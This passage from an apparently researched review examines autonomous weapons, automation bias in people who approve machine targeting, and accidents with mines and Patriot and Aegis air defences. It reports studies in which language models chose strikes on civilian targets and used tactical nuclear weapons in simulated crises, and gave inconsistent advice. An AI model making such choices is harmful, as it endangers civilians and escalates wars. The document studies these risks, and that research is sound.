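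Ranking the two weapons requires no common measure, since the drone achieves the same result with fewer civilian deaths. But Wood stipulates the figure of 20, which no sensor could have provided. Someone who thought even three deaths were too many would reject both weapons.

Critics might object that the bomb kills the cleaners as a side effect, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that in both cases the army is the attacker and the command centre is its target. This is persuasive when the bomb would have killed the same cleaners. It is less persuasive for a drone that searches a whole town, where half the people it flags may be civilians. If every predictable misidentification there counted as a side effect, the rule against targeting civilians would do little to limit how inaccurate the recognition system could be. The main limit would be proportionality, which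 nobody knows how to measure.

### Language models and the law of war

Armed forces are also interested in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mainly as decision-support systems. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence contracts from 2024 and 2025 for models that would help with planning, targeting and proposing courses of action. Researchers have begun to test whether the models' proposals would be lawful.

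*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Some involved human shields, or military targets beside protected buildings. The main legal score was the share of legal constraints that a model's plan respected. In January and February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Three large models that anyone can download scored between 76% and 82%. Companies have since released stronger models.

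Three small models that ran on a laptop did far worse, scoring between 31% and 39%. This matters because a weapon that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio has to carry its own software. Compressing the small models to save memory made them worse still, and one fell from 31% to 7.5%. Even the compressed models took an average of 17 to 20 seconds to reach a decision, while the researchers' limit was five.

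The setting also affected the tactical quality of the models' plans, which was scored separately from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85 and 0.64. Li and colleagues suggest that the models do best in conventional wars between states because their training data cover those wars most fully.

Most violations occurred because the models failed to identify that a rule applied. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. Refusing to answer did not indicate good legal judgement either, because the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused similar scenarios set in the former Soviet Union.

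These scores depend on the checklists and the models that applied them. Three experts in military law wrote the checklists, including one for proportionality that drew on earlier cases. Three language models, all among the nine being tested, applied them by majority vote. A high score therefore means that a plan satisfied these experts' checklist as the three models applied it. Lawyers who would have written a different checklist might judge the plan differently.

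*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger group of 21 commercial models with 519 prompts drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. Such prompts can show whether a model knows the rules, but a model that knows hospitals are protected can still overlook one in a long report. Written scenarios also supply much of the information a weapon would have to gather itself, such as whether a building is a hospital.

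Drinkall tested which actions language models choose when the target is already identified. In each of 90 simulated conflicts, one model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country from a list of 30. The list included strikes on military bases, on facilities with both military and civilian uses, and on plainly civilian targets such as a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth.

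Llama 3.1 averaged only 3.5 such strikes per simulation, out of a possible 252 actions. But it selected targets that the list named as civilian, so better recognition would not have prevented the strikes. All three models are now old, and Drinkall does not claim that versions adapted for military use would behave the same way.

### Simulated crises

A system that recognised every civilian could still cause many deaths if its advice made wars start or spread. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models play the governments of invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

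In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

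GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. A short trial without deadlines would still have made the model look much safer than it proved to be.

Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios. By varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times, they collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, although 8% to 22% of answers were threats to use them.

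The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen's team counted single answers. A model with an independent 2% chance of choosing to use nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. Payne's models also faced an opponent who kept escalating.

The answers were also inconsistent. Models gave the same answer to an escalation question in all five runs only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The study has no human answers, so it cannot show whether a group of advisers would have been more consistent.

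In an earlier experiment, in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' choices shifted with changes to the scenario. This is evidence against using the models of that time as advisers, but it is little evidence of how well a drone can recognise a tank.

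### The mistakes soldiers make

Soldiers misidentify people too. Trabucco and Heller describe how noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear impair recognition, and how gunners who expect to meet the enemy tend to think they see it. In one experiment they cite, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns. These findings support Arkin's hope that machines could make fewer such mistakes.

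The statistics on soldiers' errors are harder to use. Trabucco and Heller write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. That is hard to believe of the whole war, since the United Nations attributed most civilian casualties there to the Taliban and other insurgents, but it is more plausible for the casualties that international forces caused. Trabucco and Heller also report that friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War.

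The 77% is a share of losses, and it is high partly because Iraqi forces destroyed so few American vehicles. The 2% error rate of the imaginary system in the town is a share of all the civilians the system looked at. To compare the two usefully, one would need to know how many friendly vehicles the gunners saw and did not fire on.

Trabucco and Heller found no systematic comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons, and they call for one that tests each recognition task separately. A fair comparison would give both the same scenes, sensor data and time to decide, and would include people trying to deceive them. It would count missed fighters as well as wrongly flagged civilians. The results would probably differ by task. Machines would probably outperform soldiers at telling one tank from another long before they could judge whether a man on a roof was a lookout.

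Armed forces may have run such trials in secret. Wood, Robbins and colleagues note in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that militaries often classify the details of their systems or publish only some of them. Clearview AI, for example, offered Ukraine a face-recognition system that the company says draws on two billion images from Russian social media, but the system's overall reliability remains unclear. Apart from figures that journalists have reported from Gaza, the public has little information about the error rates of targeting systems in use. Without error rates, outsiders cannot tell whether any weapon aimed at people meets Simpson and Müller's condition that it expose civilians to less risk than human troops would.

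## Experiments on people who approve or supervise machine decisions

The usual safeguard against a recognition system's mistakes is a person who must approve each attack. This safeguard prevents a wrongful killing only if the person notices the mistake, trusts their own judgement over the machine's, and refuses. Several experiments have tested what people do when a machine gives them bad advice about whom to attack. Many follow it, though the proportion depends heavily on who they are and what they can check for themselves.

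*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separates two forms of automation bias. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, as when an officer in the loop approves a strike on a bus because the software labelled it a troop carrier. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an officer on the loop lets the weapon hit the bus because nothing on the screen looked unusual. Almost all the experiments below test commission, so they provide better evidence about people in the loop than about people on it.

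The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because a machine gave it. This can kill civilians too. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a correct computer identification when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI, concludes that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. People corrected fewer of the wrong labels when corrections took extra effort, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer.

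### Random advice in a simulated drone war

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of a drone that visited 12 places. At each place, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemy fighters, and four with a tilde (~) for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which one it had carried.

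The participant gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. A robot then gave its own view, and the participant answered again before either firing a missile or leaving. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and said that the decision was the participant's, but it could not process the photographs. It agreed with the participant in half the trials and disagreed in the rest, regardless of who was right, and the researchers did not tell participants how they were doing. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

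In Experiment 1, the 135 student participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy was 53.8%, barely above chance. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

Experiment 2 repeated the task online with 423 adults. They reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. A plain machine that showed its advice in a text box changed people's minds almost as often (65.1%) as an animated humanoid that talked and gestured (67.9%). Making military software look less human would therefore probably do little to stop people from deferring to it.

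The drop in accuracy applies only to the trials in which the robot disagreed, so it was about half as large over all 12 trials. The participants also may not have reasoned badly. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and those in the second experiment rated the robot better at the task than themselves. People who think an adviser is more accurate than they are should usually switch when they disagree with it.

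The robot disagreed with participants in six of 12 trials, which was weak evidence that it was faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred this. Two judges who are each right 72% of the time and make independent errors will disagree in about 40% of trials, or roughly five out of 12. The participants' mistake was to assume that a machine they were given must work well, and soldiers could easily make the same assumption.

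The task differs from military image analysis in that the photographs contained no evidence about who was in the buildings. An analyst can replay the footage, look for weapons or children, and ask a colleague. A participant who had forgotten the symbol could learn nothing from the photograph, even though it stayed on the screen for as long as they liked. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make people feel that lives were at stake, and they write that it "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures".

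The 58.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a trained analyst with good video. It is more relevant to the officer in the first section who has ten seconds to approve each vehicle on the software's list. Even for that officer it may be somewhat too high, because participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, and an officer who approves a wrong target has to change "civilian" to "enemy".

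### Soldiers in training and the general public

Holbrook's experiments had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether people deferred to the machine because it was a machine or would have deferred to any second opinion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) included both human and machine advisers. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each.

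In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The recommendations were right or wrong at random, whatever the description.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. People with some background in AI did so 25% of the time, and those with the most background 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make operators more trusting than no course would. However, these figures count both good and bad changes of mind, so they measure reliance on the machine rather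 than error.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer, second measure | 11.6% | 6.5% |
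| Second measure, adviser well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Second measure, adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

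The study has two measures of switching, and rates on the second are about half those on the first. Cadets changed their answers about 40% less often than the public on both measures. Neither group treated AI advisers very differently from human ones, so much of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to advisers in general. On the second measure, cadets switched 6.5% of the time when the adviser was an AI and 6.1% when it was a human analyst. The public switched 12.1% and 11.1% of the time, respectively.

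The figures most relevant to a wrongful attack are 18.2% and 8.3%, because they cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong. They are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves, so following the AI there fits the definition of automation bias fairly well.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues interpret them as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were no less averse than the public. But the number of rounds they report matches the total for all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the participant's first answer already agreed with the AI. Participants who were right, received matching advice and kept their answer therefore seem to count as averse. Measuring aversion would require looking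 only at participants whose first answer was wrong and who then received correct advice.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested, while the public hardly responded to this information. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. The habit is good if the army's descriptions are accurate, but it did not help in the experiment because advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others. Officers who trust a system because someone has certified it depend on the certification being right, and it may not hold in a different place.

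### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes courses on AI, may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its students, and no one assigned some cadets to take the training and others to go without it. Only 236 of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, and they may have been unusually interested or careful.

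The two groups also answered three years apart, the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point seems right, but the study also concerns how people respond to AI advice, and three years of seeing chatbots invent facts could have made anyone more sceptical of it.

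A more serious difference is that cadets were right in 77% of the practice rounds and the public in only 52%, when guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Many members of the public may therefore have been guessing, and changing one guess for another is hardly a bias. The adjusted figures take practice scores into account, but five rounds are a rough measure of ability.

The difference in skill might also hide part of the cadets' advantage, because wrong advice can only mislead people whose first answer was right, and that was probably true of more cadets. If practice scores carried over to the later rounds, about 35% of the public who were right at first gave in to wrong advice (18.2/52), compared with about 11% of cadets (8.3/77). Skill at the task seems at least as plausible an explanation for the cadets' resistance to wrong advice as lessons about AI, and an army can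 train people in both.

However, wrong suggestions from a machine can mislead even competent people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

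These doctors had the evidence in front of them and years of practice at reading it, so the result is a better warning for military image analysts than Holbrook's memory task. However, mammograms differ from drone footage, and few doctors took part.

### Advice about right and wrong

An officer who has identified everyone correctly may still have to decide whether an attack is worth the civilian deaths. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice on such a decision in *Robots in the moral loop*. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

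The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose between soldiers' and civilians' lives. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million. Each cadet made a first choice, then received written advice from the assistant to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. The cadets chose again, received advice to minimise civilian deaths instead, and made a final choice.

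The first advice changed the choices of 48.8% of cadets with a robot assistant and 47.6% of those with a human assistant. Of the 30 cadets who changed their choice, 28 changed it again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended with their original choice. About a third of all the cadets ended with a choice that protected civilians more than their first choice did, and only one ended with a choice that protected civilians less.

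The near-identical percentages do not show that robots and people are equally persuasive, because the groups were so small that a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction would be compatible with the results. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they were asked to think again. Every cadet heard the advice in the same order, so the study cannot separate the appeal of protecting civilians from the effect of hearing that advice last.

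Most cadets gave moral reasons for their decisions, such as reducing the number of deaths or the soldier's duty to accept danger. Few said they were just following the assistant, which makes simple obedience a less likely explanation. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and a cadet with a human assistant wrote, "He's an idiot". Tossell and colleagues conclude that the advice changed how much weight cadets gave to different considerations.

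This dilemma has no agreed correct answer, so the study measures influence rather than error. Influence can be good, since a cadet who had forgotten the civilians would benefit from a reminder. But an army should worry that the same people justified opposite choices within minutes, depending on which consideration the assistant had just mentioned. Whoever decides what the software recommends could then shape many officers' judgements of proportionality, while each officer sincerely believed the judgement was their own. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values together, which at least prevents the software from presenting only one side.

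### Judging before the machine does

People might resist bad advice better if they had to make their own judgment first. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether fictional defendants were guilty. In one case, a supposed AI gave a verdict that contradicted the statements. In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

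The advantage largely disappeared when the first group saw the AI's verdict and could reconsider. Only 43.2% then gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% in the group that saw the AI first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Holbrook's participants also answered before they heard from the robot, and most still deferred to it. An independent first judgement helps only if the procedure still gives it some weight after the person has seen the machine's verdict.

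But only 25 of the 150 people in this experiment agreed with the AI's wrong verdict. Most of those who answered wrongly chose "medium probability of guilt", so the AI made them unsure more often than it convinced them. The law of war requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in cases of doubt. If an approval screen offered "unsure" as an answer, and that answer stopped the attack, bad advice would lead to fewer wrongful deaths than experiments with only two answers suggest.

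Practising a task without the machine first seems to give people little protection against its errors. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), volunteers classified images of imaginary tissue samples by deciding which of two colours covered more of each sample. The AI was always wrong about one kind of sample. In the last experiment, people who started without the AI misclassified 7% of these samples when working alone and 37% once it began to advise them. People who started with the AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers removed it.

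About 80% of the participants in that experiment had noticed that the AI made errors. Knowing that a system is fallible is evidently not enough to make people reject a particular recommendation. They probably need to know when it fails, for instance that it mistakes ambulances for troop carriers at night. They also need to keep their own skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had worked with AI for several months became about 6% worse at finding tumours without it.

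### What an approval is worth

In the previous section's hypothetical example, a system watched 1,000 people in a town and flagged 19 fighters and about 20 civilians. Suppose an officer must approve each attack and, judging alone, would recognise 90% of those civilians. If the officer always acted on that judgement, two civilians would die. If the officer deferred to the machine as often as Holbrook's students did, about 12 would die, and with no officer all 20 would. In general, if the machine wrongly flags *n* civilians, and the officer recognises a share *d* of them but defers to the machine in a share *g* of those cases, then *n* × (1 − *d*(1 − *g*)) civilians die.

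Even a badly biased officer therefore saves some people, provided that nothing else changes. But an army that relies on officers to catch mistakes may lower the machine's threshold so that it misses fewer fighters. At the low threshold in that example, the machine flags 98 civilians. An officer who never gave way to the machine would reduce this to 10. One who gave way as often as the students did would leave about 61, three times as many as the machine would kill at the middle threshold with nobody checking it. Before lowering the threshold, an army would need to measure how often its own officers resist wrong recommendations.

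A military could test officers who approve machine-selected targets by mixing known false targets into training exercises and counting how many each officer approves. Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons. Such tests would also help as the software improves, because an officer who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more errors of automation bias with machines that are constantly accurate than with ones whose accuracy varies.

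This complicates the common proposal to supervise machines less as they prove reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of a general-purpose AI agent, and recommends human decisions at set points that depend on the risk and on whether the action can be undone. It would let developers relax approval requirements for reliable systems. Killing cannot be undone, so by the same reasoning attacks on people should be among the last decisions made without a careful human check.

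An officer's approval is a formality unless the officer has some evidence that the software has not interpreted, such as the original video and the recent history of the place. The officer should record a judgement before seeing the recommendation, and a judgement of "civilian" or "unsure" should block the attack until someone finds new evidence. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, since people leave errors alone when correcting them is tiresome. These measures would make officers miss some fighters, and if the army punished them for it, they would soon learn to agree with the software.

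None of the experiments establishes how many seconds are enough. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time is unclear. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time to look at the last photograph, but this helped little because the photograph didn't contain the information they needed, and time is useful only if there is something to check. A person approving an attack needs at least enough time to examine the evidence for that particular target, consider who else is nearby and, if necessary, ask for another look.

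Reports that Israeli officers in Gaza approved targets within seconds caused alarm for this reason, though Kahn and colleagues doubt those reports. Heyns and others think the person who dies is owed a human decision, and they could not accept such a quick approval as one, even if the software was right. Someone who has examined the evidence and could have refused has made a decision, but experiments cannot show whether that satisfies the demands of dignity. At three minutes each, one officer needs two hours to review the forty vehicles in the first section. An army that cannot wait that long must find more officers or attack fewer vehicles. If it shortens the reviews instead, the software is choosing the targets, even if an officer formally approves them.

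## Investigated accidents with mines and automatic air defences

Unlike experiments on automation bias, accidents with mines and automatic air defences have killed people in wars, and investigators have reconstructed some of those deaths in detail. These weapons are older and simpler than the drones now in dispute, but professional crews operated the air defences with their own lives at risk.

### Anti-personnel mines

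An anti-personnel mine is about the simplest autonomous weapon. Once a soldier has buried and armed it, its only sensor is a pressure plate or a tripwire. Weight on a plate does not show whether someone is a soldier, a farmer or a child, so whoever laid the mine cannot direct it at fighters. A mine can also stay live for decades, and no one can predict who will be walking there by then. Either fault is enough to make an attack indiscriminate in law.

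Syria is an example of the second fault. Many civilians went home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, and in 2025 casualties from mines and leftover explosives rose by more than 50%, to 1,602. A mine that kills a returning farmer after the fighting has stopped is still working as its makers intended.

Those figures come from *Landmine Monitor*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The latest edition counted 6,929 people killed or injured worldwide in 2025, 84% of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) adds that at least 1,955 of the 6,929 people died. For 2024, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) gave 6,279 casualties, including 1,945 deaths, and a civilian share of 90%.

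The totals include casualties from shells and bombs that failed to explode when they landed, so mines did not cause all of this harm. Armies may hide their own losses, which would make the civilian share look too high. But even if they hid another 2,000 military casualties in 2025, civilians would still make up about 65% of the total.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outlaws the production, use, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines that their victims set off. Its preamble cites the rules that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause unnecessary suffering. The treaty makes no exception for fenced and mapped minefields or for mines that a timer disarms, although a timer would largely prevent mines from remaining dangerous after the war. It allows mines that a soldier detonates by hand after seeing who is there, and it does not cover mines built to destroy vehicles.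 The signatories therefore banned weapons that target people without a human decision, which is close to what many critics of autonomous weapons want now.

Five states have since left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be bound on 27 December 2025, and MAG, a mine-clearance charity, expected Finland to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) confirms that all five withdrawals took effect. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty while it fights Russia, which never joined. Landmine Monitor (2025) considers the suspension unlawful under the treaty's terms. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, and the treaty now binds 162 countries.

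The governments leaving the treaty cite the threat from Russia, not any improvement in mines. Their best argument is that a mined border might prevent harm by deterring or slowing an invasion that would kill far more people than the mines would. That could be right for a guarded strip that civilians can't enter, if the fences and maps survive the war and somebody clears the mines afterwards.

### The Patriot in Iraq

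The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A switch sets whether it fires only if an operator authorises the shot (semi-automatic mode, with the operator "in the loop") or fires unless an operator stops it (automatic mode, with the operator "on the loop").

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States operated briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard would have fired at the edge of space during a nuclear exchange, when commanders would have accepted almost any risk of error. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had studied the Patriot since the late 1970s, found with colleagues that its automatic mode handled ambiguous situations badly, and the army at first told units not to use it. In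 the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each interception, so the army used automatic mode, judged it a success and came to trust it. Hawley wrote a warning in 1992, but it had little effect.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

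The inquiry summary, the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists a series of contributory factors:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, so a jet coming in to land could meet them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not display.
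- The battery could not check a second identification code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.
- The army had taught crews to fire early and trust the system. Had this crew waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

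The crew had followed their rules of engagement, which the British inquiry counted among the causes. US Central Command also found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command officials blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed equipment. The British explanation seems better, because equipment fails in every war, and a defence that treats aircraft as hostile when they send no identification signal needs another way to recognise friendly ones.

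After this accident, commanders wanted an extra check before each shot. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. No launcher could then fire until someone switched it back to "ready". On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the Patriots were still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. According to Hawley, the interceptor's seeker then searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

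If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. The step that commanders had added to give people more control would have caused the launch, because the officer did not know or remember what "ready" would do. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this judgement relied on hindsight. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the pilot's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished.

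### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed the Patriot's full record in the invasion. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It destroyed eight and probably the ninth, and none of them hurt anyone. But it also killed the three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot also made an identification error, mistaking a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacking it.

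The board found three shortfalls. First, the encrypted identification system "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown this for years, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and ships did not share data well enough to build a common picture of the airspace. Third, the army ran the Patriot largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 coalition flights.

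Errors were rare but made up a large share of the shooting because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, just as civilians far outnumbered fighters in the earlier town example. American Patriots engaged 11 targets, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. Yet two accidents in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. If the Patriots had fired on one friendly flight in every thousand, which might sound like a good result in a test, they would have attacked 41 friendly aircraft along with the nine missiles. Flights are a crude measure, since many never came near a battery and others passed several, but any better measure would have the same imbalance.

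The board recommended more operator involvement and control. An earlier army briefing went further and urged units to run the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing also said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", though "autonomous" here seems to mean a battery cut off from its headquarters, as it did in the Tornado inquiry.

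Putting an operator back in charge helps only if the operator is competent. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes the army's inquiry, which called the Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training. Instructors drilled routines and gave little practice in judgement. The army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training did not cover this.

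Hawley doubts that training alone would be enough. The general who commissioned his study described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and people are poor at staying alert for something that may never happen. American policy had long demanded "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it. In Hawley's experience, officials declared the requirement met if there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He thinks a mass missile attack requires automation, but he objects to the army's use of a mode built for such an attack in a war where almost everything in the sky was friendly.

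### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis system, a network of radar and computers, tracked the airliner, but crew members mistook it for an F-14 fighter and told the captain, Will Rogers III, that it was descending towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, he ordered the crew to fire two missiles at it, which killed all 290 people on board.

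According to the first official account, the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying more slowly. The ship's recordings showed the climb. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, which relied on leaks before the report came out, described overwrought sailors who misread the radar data and passed faulty information to Rogers. Fogarty thought that one operator's report of a military identification signal had convinced others that they faced an F-14, and that they then unconsciously interpreted later information to fit that belief.

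People were in the loop and the machine's data were right, but the crew still killed 290 civilians. Kahn and colleagues describe this as overriding a correct computer identification, which slightly oversimplifies what happened. Aegis gave the right altitude, but the crew had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The Pentagon promised to modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, which was not in the gunfight, had concluded that the aircraft was no threat.

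The case supports Arkin's claim that fear distorts what soldiers see. A program that refused to fire on a climbing aircraft in a civilian corridor would have spared Flight 655. But somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and the Patriot's programmers did not write one that spared a Tornado coming in to land. The Patriot crew believed a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew did not believe correct readings, so telling crews to trust the machine more, or less, may simply replace one kind of accident with the other. A separate piece of evidence and the time to look at it would have helped both crews.

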